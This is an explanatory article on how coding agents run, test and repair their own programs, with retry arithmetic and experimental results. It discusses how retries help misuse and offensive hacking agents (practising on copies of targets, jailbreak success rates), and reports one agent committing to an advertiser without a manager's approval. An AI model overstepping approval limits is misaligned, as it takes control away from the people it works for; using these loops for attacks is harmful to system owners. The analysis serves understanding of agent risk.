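# Execution feedback loops that let AI agents debug and deploy their own outputs

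## How an AI agent runs, checks and repairs its own work

An AI agent is a language model that chooses actions, carries them out through software tools and receives the results. Many agents write computer programs and can run them. In an execution feedback loop, an agent runs its program, reads the result, changes the program and runs it again until the program works or the agent reaches a limit on steps, time or money. Programmers use the loop for everyday work such as fixing bugs and adding features. In an April 2026 survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 37% of respondents used AI agents at work every day, up from 14% in 2025 (Stack Overflow, *Agents on a leash*, 2026).

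The same loop may also make misuse easier. A person who wants a harmful program but cannot write one gains little from a model whose first attempts usually fail, unless someone can repair them. If the agent repairs its own code, it may still deliver a working program.

### Who finishes the job

AI-written code often comes close to working but fails. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reported that 66% of respondents to Stack Overflow's 2025 survey had encountered AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45.2% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. Debugging, or finding and fixing the flaws that make a program malfunction, is a separate skill from writing code. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* described a quiz in which developers who relied on AI fell furthest behind on the debugging questions.

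Someone using a chatbot that only returns text has to copy out the program, install any other software it needs, run it and interpret the error. Instead of interpreting the error themselves, they can paste it back into the chat and try the next version. This takes more patience than knowledge, so a novice can make some progress without an agent. It works less well when the machine is set up wrongly, when the program fails without an error message, or when the repair takes dozens of rounds.

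With an agent, the user no longer needs to set up the machine, interpret errors, find the faulty line or work out how to fix it. The user still has to say what the program should do, provide any accounts and passwords the job requires, and judge whether the finished program does what it should. That judgement may be the hardest part for a novice, who has no independent way to tell a correct program from one that merely runs.

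### One small job, turn by turn

Suppose a user has a folder with an empty program file and a file of six tests. The user asks an agent to write a program that turns dates such as "3 March 2026" into "2026-03-03" and to publish it in the company's internal software library once the tests pass.

The request goes to the scaffold, the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and rules for stopping. The scaffold passes the request to the model with a list of tools. The model can only produce text, so its first reply is a line in an agreed format that requests a list of the files. The scaffold sends back the file names. On the second turn, the model requests the test file and receives its contents. On the third, it writes the program, which the scaffold saves, and on the fourth, it requests a test run. Five tests pass, but the sixth fails on "3 Sept 2026" because the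 date routine accepts "Sep" but not "Sept". The error message contains the rejected text and the pattern it failed to match.

The model now receives that message as part of its input. On the fifth turn it outputs a one-line edit that replaces "Sept" with "Sep" before the conversion, and on the sixth the program passes all six tests in a new run. On the seventh turn the model outputs a request to publish the program. The scaffold checks that the user has permitted this, uploads the program under the company's account and returns a confirmation. The model then signals that it has finished, and the scaffold stops.

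The six tests are the verifier here, which is what the agent uses to check whether an attempt worked. The memory is a record of actions and results that the scaffold keeps and resends, since the model retains nothing between calls. The stopping rule is the finish signal, with a cap on the number of turns in case the signal never comes.

Connecting these parts takes very little code. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) describes Ark, a small working agent whose central loop takes 18 lines. Ark has five tools: list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests and finish. Each request to the model includes a summary of progress and the four most recent steps. Ark solved eight of ten small maintenance tasks, averaging about seven tool calls and 23 seconds per task, and the whole trial cost less than half a dollar. The choice of model mattered a good deal. Valente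 had first tried two open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, but they did not reliably keep to the agreed format or produce usable edits. A competent programmer could rebuild the loop in an afternoon, but models differ in how well they use the results that come back.

Larger agents have much the same structure. For *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) read the source code of 13 open-source coding scaffolds and found that in every scaffold where the model picks its own next action, it can read, search, edit and execute code. One deliberately minimal agent does all four with a single command-line tool.

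Stopping rules need care because an agent that has run out of turns can look much like one that has finished. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends naming the possible endings in advance (success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted) and never counting an error or a spent budget as success. Macedo examined fifty publicly shared sets of loop instructions and found that 74% named their endings.

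### More actions, or a new attempt

The date example took place within one attempt. The agent kept its record of earlier steps and added actions to it, which is the inner loop. A scaffold can also run an outer loop that discards the attempt, clears the memory and starts again from the original request. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), a Princeton-led study of hacking agents, describes the two as nested loops with separate limits on the number of attempts and the rounds of interaction within each.

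The loops recover from failure in different ways. In self-repair, the agent looks at its failed attempt, usually with the error output, and corrects it, as it did with "Sept". In resampling, the agent starts again without looking at the failed attempt. A language model's output varies from run to run, so each fresh attempt is another chance to succeed.

How well an agent repairs its own work depends on the information it gets about a failure. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) had two small models plan solutions to fifty simple text-adventure games, with at most four tries per game. One of the models won 14 games when it received only the raw error after a failed plan. It won 18 when the feedback also gave the location of the fault and the rejected command, and 36 when it added a list of commands that would have been valid at that point. Few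 real programs print a list of valid alternatives when they crash, so the larger gain probably overstates how much feedback would help in ordinary self-repair. On a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four tries to eight produced no extra wins with the raw error alone, so more tries do not necessarily lead to more progress.

An inner loop can also get stuck. Wei and colleagues note that agents sometimes fixate on one direction and output the same command repeatedly, which a higher cap on rounds does little to fix. A fresh attempt breaks the repetition by discarding the record that led to it, but this also discards anything useful the agent had learned.

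Working systems use both independent attempts and repeated repair. Agentless, one of the scaffolds in Rombaut's study, independently produces 20 candidate fixes by default and picks one by majority vote. Six of the nine scaffolds in which the model directs the work rely on refining a single attempt. SWE-agent, a research agent from Princeton and Carnegie Mellon, can run several complete attempts, each with its own repairs, and use a reviewing model to choose among the results.

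### Whether a failure leaves a trace

The outer loop assumes that the task is resettable, meaning that the agent can return to the starting point after a failed attempt. Someone solving a photocopied crossword can start again on a fresh copy, but someone guessing the PIN of a bank card that locks after three wrong tries can't start over, because each wrong guess brings the card closer to locking.

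Wei and colleagues call a computing task "non-stateful" if it can be reset and "stateful" if it cannot. Analysing a program file on one's own machine is non-stateful because the file can be copied without limit, but getting past a login page that locks an account after repeated failures is stateful. In their scheme, an agent gets one attempt at a stateful target. It can adjust during that attempt but cannot undo a step that made matters worse.

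Resetting takes extra work even where it is possible. DARS-Agent, another scaffold that Rombaut examined, explores alternative repairs by restoring a clean copy of its working environment and replaying every earlier command up to the point where the alternatives diverge, so the work grows with the number of commands to replay. When a target can't be reset, an attacker can sometimes build a copy, practise on it as often as the budget allows, and save the single attempt for the original. How much that helps depends on how faithful the copy is, and outsiders often cannot see enough of a private network to reproduce it.

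### Why code and computer security give clear feedback

Both kinds of retry need a verifier, and some fields have much better ones than others. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks, such as sudoku, are far easier to check than to solve. Other tasks are harder to check, such as proposing a novel diet, which is quick to do but takes years to test. He lists five properties that make a check useful for training AI, and they matter just as much when an agent checks its own work: people agree on what a good answer is, the check takes seconds, it can handle many answers at once, its results closely match real quality, and it can rank answers as better or worse.

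Code does well on most of these once someone has written tests. A test suite for the date program runs in under a second, costs almost nothing, gives the same result every time for the same code, and returns an error message that helps locate the fault. An agent can test and revise its code a hundred times while a chemist waits for one reaction to finish.

The weak point is that the verdict may not match the quality of the work. In the date program, the repair that replaces "Sept" with "Sep" also turns "September" into "Sepember", so a date that the first version handled correctly now fails. If none of the six tests includes the word "September", they all pass and the agent publishes a broken program. This is a false success, an attempt that the agent or its verifier accepts although it did not meet the real goal. Both of Ark's failures in Valente's trial were of this type. The edits passed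 the visible tests but failed hidden ones that Valente ran afterwards. In one case, Ark had renamed a function but left another part of the program calling it by its old name.

The problem gets worse when the agent writes its own tests. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, tested this on four models that are now old. Depending on the model and the problem set, only about 44% to 59% of the self-written test suites were entirely correct. On a standard set of 164 short problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 94.5% on the first try. Two rounds of detailed feedback from correct tests raised that to 97.6%, while two rounds with the model's own tests lowered it to 87.2%. Current models write better tests, but a loop still pushes a program towards whatever its verifier accepts, even where the verifier is wrong.

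Macedo ranks fixed checks, such as a program's exit code, as the top kind of verifier, followed by written rules, slower evidence from real use, another model's opinion and finally a person's approval. Seventy percent of the fifty loops relied mainly on the top two kinds.

An agent attacking a computer system can usually tell from the system's response whether it has succeeded. As Wei and colleagues point out, a successful agent has gained new access or obtained information that the system was hiding. The agent therefore depends less on tests it writes itself, which may contain mistakes. Wei and colleagues call verifiers for cybersecurity tasks perfect, which is fair for contests in which the organisers plant a secret string for the winner to find, but too strong for live networks. There, a captured account may lead to a worthless decoy, and successful access does not show whether anyone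 noticed. The result is also all-or-nothing, so it falls short on the last of Jason Wei's properties. Until the attack works, the agent has only error messages and partial clues to go on.

### Debugging and deploying

When the date program passed its tests, it was finished but not yet in use. Deploying a program means putting it to work on the system it is meant for, which depends on the agent's access as well as its ability to write code. Publishing the date program took an account with the right permissions, a network connection and a place to put it. Debugging needs only a machine to run the code on.

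Scaffolds often enforce the difference. Ark works on a temporary copy of the project, can run only one fixed test command and applies edits only after the user approves them; it has no tool for publishing anything. OpenAI's Codex CLI uses the operating system to restrict the agent's access to files and the network, though Rombaut found that it also gives the model a tool for requesting wider access during a session. Whoever controls the scaffold can change these settings. Someone bent on misuse can therefore grant an agent every permission on their own computer, but not on anyone else's. An agent that has perfected a harmful program there must still get it onto a system whose owner is trying to keep it out. Often that system also cannot be reset, which removes the easy retries that simplified debugging.

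In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 61% of those developing with AI used it for debugging, but only 20% used it for deploying, operating or troubleshooting production systems (the live systems that customers depend on). The gap reflects what people are willing to hand over to AI, which may be much less than agents can do. Ease of checking seems to be part of the reason. In the full results, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), the most common answer on trust, given by 48% of respondents, was that they trust AI output when they can easily verify it.

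## The arithmetic of retries

Retries can raise a low success rate very quickly. Suppose an agent completes a task with probability p on any one attempt, its attempts are independent of each other, and it can tell when it has succeeded. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one succeeds, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

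pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds one time in ten has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 attempts, and it needs 44 attempts for a 99% chance. If it succeeds one time in a hundred, its chance in 20 attempts is only 18%. When success rates are low, an agent with a tenth of the success rate needs about ten times as many attempts to have the same chance of succeeding at least once.

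In practice nobody knows p. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives an estimate that is too low on average, especially with few runs. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use the standard estimator instead. They run a task n times, count the c successes, and calculate how often a random choice of k runs out of the n would include at least one success:

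pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. If two of ten runs succeed, 56 of the 120 possible groups of three contain no success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53%. The score for a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, is the average of these estimates over its tasks.

### Ten steps in a row

The longer a job is, the more likely an agent is to fail somewhere along the way. If a job has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 70% of the time, its chance of getting all ten right is 0.7^10, or 2.8%. If the agent can reliably check each step before moving on and gets three tries per step, its chance of passing a given step rises to 1 − 0.3^3, or 97.3%, and its chance of finishing all ten rises to 76%. With five tries per step, its chance of finishing the job is 98%. The loop matters for misuse because it lets a model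 that would almost never finish the job in one pass finish it most of the time.

Much of the gain comes from checking at every step, which limits the agent to at most 30 steps in total. If the agent can check only the finished job and has to start over when it fails, it needs about 50 complete attempts, or up to 500 steps, to reach the same 76%.

Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyze such checking in *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*. With a perfect check and no limit on tries, the ten-step job takes an average of 10/0.7, or about 14 tries. Without a check, an agent can still repeat each step and compare the results. But on tasks where later steps don't reveal an early mistake, the number of repeats per step has to grow with the logarithm of the number of steps. Checks also cost money, so it can be cheaper to check every few steps and redo the whole stretch after a failure. Zhao and colleagues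 derive a formula for the best spacing, and in tests on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, their forecasts identified the cheapest spacing at every checking price they tried.

This arithmetic assumes that the model can do every step, that each try is independent of the others, that the check is accurate, and that a failed try does no lasting harm. Real tasks can break any of these assumptions.

### Averages that hide impossible tasks

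Suppose p = 0.5 for half of a set of tasks and p = 0 for the other half, which the model cannot solve. The average success rate is 25%, and with p = 0.25 the formula predicts that ten tries will solve 94% of the tasks. Ten tries actually solve nearly all of the first half and none of the second, or about 50% of the total.

Brown and colleagues found a similar shortfall when they gave several now-old models up to 10,000 attempts at each of a set of mathematics and programming problems. They limited attempts to 250 on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real issues from public software projects. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of those issues with one attempt and 56% with 250. If every issue had a 15.9% chance of being solved on each attempt, 20 attempts would have solved 97%.

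The share of problems solved, c, roughly followed a power law in the exponent, c ≈ exp(a·k^b), where k is the number of attempts and a and b are negative numbers that the researchers fitted to each model and benchmark. c keeps rising over thousands of attempts, but each further gain requires multiplying the number of attempts. The fit was poor for one model on formal mathematics, and the Pythia models solved none of the contest programming problems in 10,000 attempts.

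The law was puzzling because the chance of repeated failure on any single task, (1 − p)^k, falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, examined part of the same data problem by problem and found that failure fell exponentially on each one. The power law appears only in the average, and it comes from the problems with very low p. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across tasks, the average failure rate after k tries is 1/(k + 1), which is 10% after nine tries and still 1% after 99. For a single task with p = 0.5, the chance of failing all nine tries is 0.2%. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law exactly when the number of tasks with p near zero follows one too. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same law from how difficulty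 varies across tasks.

This also explains an exception. In an experiment on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with requests that its developer trained it to refuse), success against Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law. Every harmful prompt had worked within the permitted number of tries, so no very hard cases remained to slow the average. The power law seems to reflect the mix of tasks in a benchmark as much as the model. For one particular job, the chance of success depends on that job's p, which cannot be worked out from a benchmark average.

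### Tries that fail for the same reason

A second try helps less when it tends to fail for the same reason as the first. In self-repair, a wrong diagnosis can carry over from round to round. Resampling avoids that, but it uses the same model, which has the same gaps in its knowledge. Suppose each step of the ten-step job has a 5% chance of being one the model cannot do at all. However many tries the agent gets, its chance of finishing the job cannot exceed 0.95^10, or about 60%.

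Shared causes of failure also make results agree more from run to run. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that, for a given average success rate, they lower the chance of succeeding at least once and raise the chance of succeeding every time. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) reports results that fit this pattern for current models doing simulated office work. The best agent, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort, succeeded in 68.2% of single runs. If every run had independently succeeded at that rate, the agent would have succeeded at least once in three tries on 97% of tasks and all three times on 32%. The actual figures were 84.0% and 50.0%.

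A second copy of the same model may add very little. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), two agents running the same model failed 39.4% and 37.2% of their missions. If their failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of missions, but both failed on 36.3%. The second agent succeeded on only about 8% of the missions that the first one failed. In some of the experiments the first agent handed its work to the second, which can spread a failure directly, but the failures were also strongly correlated when the two worked in parallel. Using models from different companies reduced the correlation but did not eliminate it. Part of the overlap must come from some missions being harder than others, and separating that effect from shared mistakes takes many runs of each mission.

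### Checks that accept wrong answers

So far the agent has always known when it succeeded. Suppose instead that its verifier accepts every correct attempt and also a share f of the wrong ones. An attempt is then correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong but accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The agent stops at the first accepted attempt, which is correct with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

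With p = 0.2 and f = 5%, this comes to 83%. With p = 0.01, it comes to 17%. The number of tries does not appear in the formula. More tries make the agent more likely to get an accepted result, but that result is no more likely to be correct. A verifier that wrongly rejects some correct work is usually less of a problem, because it mostly just makes the agent try more times.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on short programming problems. They collected at least 50 solutions per problem from each of a range of models, then ran the solutions that passed the ordinary tests through much more thorough ones. Accepted solutions from weaker models failed the thorough tests more often. For some of the weaker models, even an accepted solution was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so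 no number of retries could have matched GPT-4o's accuracy.

When tasks differ in difficulty, each rejection makes it more likely that the task is hard. Stroebl and colleagues built a simple model of this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B. The success rate is 87% on easy tasks and 13% on hard ones, 42% of tasks are hard, and the verifier accepts a quarter of wrong answers. After one rejection, the chance that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%. By the third try, the agent is more likely to produce a wrong answer that the verifier accepts (21%) than a correct one (15%). If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the agent should give up after two tries. In their experiments, when a wrong answer did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit was five tries or fewer for all four models they compared.

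Later work supports and extends this. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), human experts rechecked accepted answers to mathematics problems, and the answers that had taken more attempts to be accepted were wrong more often. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) also accounts for correlation between different models' attempts and between repeated checks of the same attempt, and tests the resulting theory on software agents.

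On a long job, false acceptances accumulate. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) analyses retries at each step with an imperfect check, and concludes that adding retries reduces only the risk of running out of tries. If the check in the ten-step job accepts 5% of wrong steps, three tries per step give a correct result 64% of the time, compared with 76% for a perfect check. Even unlimited tries give only 81%.

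How much this limits misuse depends on the verifier. Attackers can usually tell whether a break-in worked, as Wei and colleagues argue, so f may be close to zero for break-ins, and the ceiling would then matter much less.

### Failures that cannot be undone

Some failures prevent further tries, as when a login page locks an account. Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, ends the effort with probability q, and otherwise changes nothing. Even with unlimited tries, the agent succeeds with probability p/(p + q). With p = 0.1 and q = 0.05, that limit is 67%, and the chance of success within 20 tries is 64%, compared with 88% if q were 0. Wei and colleagues' stricter rule allows only one attempt, so pass@k equals p.

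Office work has failures like this too. In one CoworkerBench task, GPT-6.2 Astra offered an advertiser a replacement time slot before the sales manager had approved it. It then tried to withdraw the offer in one run, but the advertiser had already received the email, and the run counted as a failure.

A failure can also be partial, in that an action that returns an error may already have taken effect, and retrying without checking would then repeat it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) reports that agents become more reliable when they check the state of the outside system before trying again.

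### Failure rates on long tasks

Most real work doesn't divide neatly into ten steps. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, instead rates tasks by how long they take a person. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute on this scale. Its success rate then halves over a fixed length of task, its half-life T, so that on a task of length t

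success rate = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a half-life of one hour, meaning it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, would reach 99% only on tasks of about 52 seconds.

A task would behave this way if it were a chain of steps and any failed step ended the task. Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data well, and took this as indirect evidence that agents were not very good at recovering from their mistakes. Retries within a step would lengthen the half-life. In the ten-step example, allowing three tries per step increases it from about two steps to about 25.

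There were early signs that the failure rate was not constant. If it were, the longest task an agent can do 80% of the time should be about a third as long as the longest it can do half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) puts it at between a quarter and a sixth. In February 2026, after a reanalysis of METR's data with a more flexible curve, Ord gave up the constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and concluded that the failure rate falls as a task proceeds. Agents would then do better on very long tasks than the half-life model predicts, and worse on very short ones. With the typical value Ord quotes for the new curve, the agent in the example would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three seconds. Another curve that fits slightly better can give task lengths 20 times longer, and Ord calls the 99% figures "deeply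 uncertain".

Even the falling failure rate may be a result of averaging across tasks. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others, the average success curve still flattens with length, because the successes on long tasks come mostly from the easier ones. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 paper. Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) proved that METR's success curve cannot be used to distinguish such a mixture from a failure rate that really falls during a task.

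Agreement between repeated runs of the same task points to differences between tasks. Ruiqi Zhao cites a finding that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all successes or all failures, against about 60% expected from independent runs. Zhao's own reanalysis found no evidence that failure rates fall over the course of a task, and some evidence that they rise for the strongest models. This reading assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a separate one-hour task, which may not be true. In a test on chains of simple arithmetic, a small open-weight model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the request.

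Separate data in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) give the original idea more support. A constant rate of loss fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success dropped off past some threshold length. The half-life is still a reasonable rough guide near the 50% length, but it is a poor basis for claims about 99% reliability.

### When retries make a model reliable

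A false acceptance and an irreversible failure both end the loop without a success. Let p be the chance that a try succeeds, and h the chance that it ends the loop in either of these ways. With unlimited tries, an agent gets through one step with probability p/(p + h) and through n steps with probability (p/(p + h))^n. Success on a long job therefore depends on the ratio of p to h, so a weak model with a very good verifier can beat a stronger model with a poor one.

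Retries make a partly capable model reliable under three conditions. The model must have a real chance of succeeding at every step of the particular job, and that chance must not shrink after failed tries. The budget must allow several times 1/p tries per step when p is small. And the ratio p/h must be much larger than the number of steps. The limits below are for a 95% chance of finishing ten steps.

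| Chance of success per try | Tries per step, if h is zero | Highest h, if tries are unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 5 | 1 in 280 |
| 10% | 51 | 1 in 1,950 |
| 1% | 525 | 1 in 19,500 |

Each limit alone uses up the whole 5% allowance for failure, so a real agent with a finite budget and an imperfect check would have to do somewhat better than both limits.

The same model can meet these conditions when it debugs a program on its user's machine but fail to meet them when it deploys the program on someone else's system. In debugging, h comes mostly from gaps in the tests. Deployment adds irreversible failures, which raise h, and no number of extra tries makes up for the increase.

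## Controlled experiments on code repair

An agent that fixes its program on the third try may have used the error messages to find the fault, or it may just have needed two more tries. To separate these explanations, researchers give a model the same number of tries without showing it what went wrong. Comparing the results shows whether seeing what went wrong helps the model on its next try or misleads it.

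### Repair and resampling at equal cost

In *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared repairing failed programs with spending the whole budget on new ones. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Code Llama, a small open-weight model. For repair, a model wrote several programs, received the error messages from a test run, explained why each program had failed and wrote a corrected version. Both new and repaired programs counted towards the budget.

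On 300 interview and contest problems, whether repair helped GPT-4 depended on how it divided its budget between new programs and repairs. Ten new programs with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 new programs. Two new programs with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 new ones. Varied starting points helped more than repeated work on the same faulty program. It was also hard to predict where repair would do better than writing new programs, because a model's repairs succeed most often on easy problems, which it can also most easily solve afresh.

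The models of 2023 often could not work out from an error message what was wrong with their code, and this was the main limit on repair. When Olausson and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5's explanations of its errors with GPT-4's, repair beat resampling at every budget. When they replaced GPT-4's explanations with those of human programmers, the share of repaired programs that passed the tests rose from 33.3% to 52.6%.

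### Self-correction rates and their baselines

A natural measure of a repair loop is its self-correction rate, the share of initial failures that the agent goes on to fix. If an agent solves a share s₁ of tasks at the first attempt and a share s_K within K attempts, then

self-correction rate = (s_K − s₁) / (1 − s₁)

Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, use the same quantity and call it "normalized gain". Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, measured it for seven models on 164 short programming problems, with up to four repairs per problem. The gain ranged from 29.6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 72.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

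Such figures count every later success as an effect of the feedback loop, whatever caused it. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected 63.6% of its failures, but some of its first answers failed only because Arimbur's software could not extract the program from the surrounding text. A second answer can avoid that problem without the model having identified a fault in its code, and it can also succeed by luck.

Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, measured how much of the rate remains after allowing for luck. The experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight programming model, in sizes of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, on 378 short Python tasks. If the first program failed, the model had up to eight retries under one of four conditions:

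- Resampling: the model received only the original task.
- Placebo: it also received its failed program and a notice that the program was wrong.
- Feedback: it received the failed program and the real test output, which gave the failing input, the expected result and the actual result.
- Reflection: it received the same feedback and an instruction to diagnose the fault in writing before changing the program.

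| Share of tasks solved | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Resampling | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% |
| Placebo | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% |
| Feedback | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% |

Feedback raised the smallest model's score by 12.2 percentage points over a single attempt, correcting 28% of its failures. Resampling, in which the model tries again without seeing its failed program, corrected 42% of the same failures. The usual comparison with a single attempt therefore attributes the gain from extra tries to error messages, and it doesn't show that resampling would have worked better.

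The placebo condition helps show where the loss occurs. Unlike resampling, it shows the model its failed program, but it gives no information about the fault. Scores are 6.1 points lower with placebo than with resampling at 1.5B and 6.9 points lower at 3B, more than chance would plausibly explain. Feedback adds the test output, and the differences from placebo of 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points are too small to distinguish from zero. At 7B, resampling and feedback are statistically tied. Resampling also produced the least text at every size, while reflection produced 5.5 times as much at 1.5B and 2.5 times as much at 7B.

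In all four conditions, about half of the total improvement came within the first two retries, and almost all of it had come by the seventh.

### Anchoring on a failed program

Verma attributes the loss to anchoring, the tendency of a model that sees its failed program to write nearly the same one again. Between 33% and 68% of retries were near-copies of the previous attempt when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% under resampling. Near-copies still count toward the retry limit, so if half of an agent's eight retries repeat a failed program, it has tried only four new ones.

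To test whether prompt length alone confuses small models, Verma also added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt, but the examples had no measurable effect. The penalty also appeared when the 1.5B model ran at full numerical precision instead of in compressed form, and in a second model family, DeepSeek-Coder. Written reflection cut near-copies by roughly a third but still scored 6.1 points below resampling with the 1.5B model.

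The penalty shrinks as first attempts improve. DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B solved 20.1% of tasks at the first attempt and lost 13.8 points when shown its failed programs under the placebo condition. Qwen 7B solved 70.9% and lost 1.9 points. Qwen 3B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, which fell in between with nearly equal first scores, lost 6.9 and 4.5 points. Verma's explanation is that models of all sizes anchor about equally, but a stronger model's failed program is more often nearly right, so a small edit can fix it. Small edits can't fix a weak model's program if its method is wrong altogether.

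Across six configurations, the correlation between first-attempt score and penalty was 0.96. Part of this is arithmetic, since a model that solves most tasks on the first attempt has few failures left on which to incur a penalty. As a share of initial failures, the penalty was about 17% for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B and Qwen 3B, 11% for DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B and 7% for Qwen 7B. The penalty still declines by this measure, but only in the two largest models, and six configurations are too few to determine where the decline ends.

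Arimbur's results suggest that repair may work better than resampling in larger models. With five attempts each, Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% of problems by resampling and 76.8% by repair. Llama 3.3 70B solved 90.9% by resampling and 93.3% by repair, and repair used less than half as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). Llama 4 Scout also did better with repair, and Qwen3 32B tied. But the 2.4-point gain for the 70B model amounts to only four problems. The two methods also used different temperature settings, which control how much a model's output varies, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the error messages.

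### A study that found value in test output

*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026), published a month before Verma's paper, seems to contradict it. The study covered three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and concentrated on 290 model-task pairs in which none of eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. Each pair got four new tries under each of five conditions, and a rescue counted only if the new program also passed a set of hidden tests.

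| What the model saw besides the task | Cases rescued, of 290 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (resampling) | 26 |
| Its best failed program | 8 |
| The failed program and a list of generic reminders | 11 |
| A list of failed tests, without the program | 15 |
| The failed program and the list of failed tests | 26 |

The failed-test feedback listed up to six inputs on which the program had gone wrong, with the results it should have produced. The most tightly controlled comparison is between that list and the generic reminders, because the program, the instruction and the number of bullet points were the same. The failed tests led to a repair in 22 cases where the reminders did not, and the reverse was true in 7. İşcan concludes that counterevidence from running the program has value of its own, which Verma did not find.

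In both studies, showing the failed program without test output led to worse results than a fresh start, and adding test output did not do significantly better than a fresh start. In İşcan's data, the test output only offset the harm of showing the failed program. The studies disagree on whether real test output beats a placebo.

The Verma and İşcan studies differ in design, which could explain their different results. Verma retried every task that had failed once, and a fresh attempt would have solved many of those anyway. İşcan kept only tasks that had survived eight attempts, and a model may need new information to solve those. İşcan also gave the model more information, showing it up to six failed tests at a time and the best program so far. Neither study varied these features, so it isn't clear which of them matters.

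Chance may also play a part. The studies overlap only in testing Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on the same set of Python tasks. There, the failed tests rescued 6 of İşcan's 47 cases and the reminders rescued 2, which is too few to support a conclusion. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the reminders did better than the failed tests. The evidence that counterevidence helps models this small is suggestive at best, and even if the effect is real, resampling works at least as well.

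McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, reports a large improvement from repair with execution feedback in models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, but no improvement in preliminary trials of pipelines that passed only text between models. These results are compatible with both placebo studies. Verma's feedback condition also did far better than a single attempt, but it did worse than resampling.

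### What the feedback contains

Some error messages reveal much more than others. In Arimbur's experiment, models eventually fixed about 77% of failures caused by an undefined name, where the message identifies the name. They fixed only about 45% of failures in which the program ran normally but gave a wrong answer, where the message shows that the logic is faulty but not where the fault is.

Ray and Goyal's experiment with text-adventure games, run on a test system called VeriHarness, is the clearest evidence that the content of feedback matters. Their second model, Llama 3.1 8B, won 8 of 50 games with the raw error message, 9 when the message also gave the location of the fault and the rejected command, and 29 when it also listed the valid commands. As with the model described earlier, most of the gain came from that list. The format made almost no difference. Llama won 29 games whether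 the information came as ordinary sentences or as labelled data fields, and the earlier model won 35 and 36. However, the experiment did not test resampling, and its main runs used a setting that removes most random variation, so the raw-error baseline may have been weaker than a set of fresh attempts.

Feedback from a stronger model can provide some of the information that an error message lacks. Cupiał and colleagues gave thirteen open-weight models, with 1 to 120 billion parameters, up to ten attempts at problems in four fields. On programming contest problems, the models solved an average of 52.8% when they retried without guidance, 57.0% when they wrote their own feedback, and 68.7% with feedback from the best available model. Across the four fields, the best outside feedback raised scores by 9 to 17 percentage points over unguided retries.

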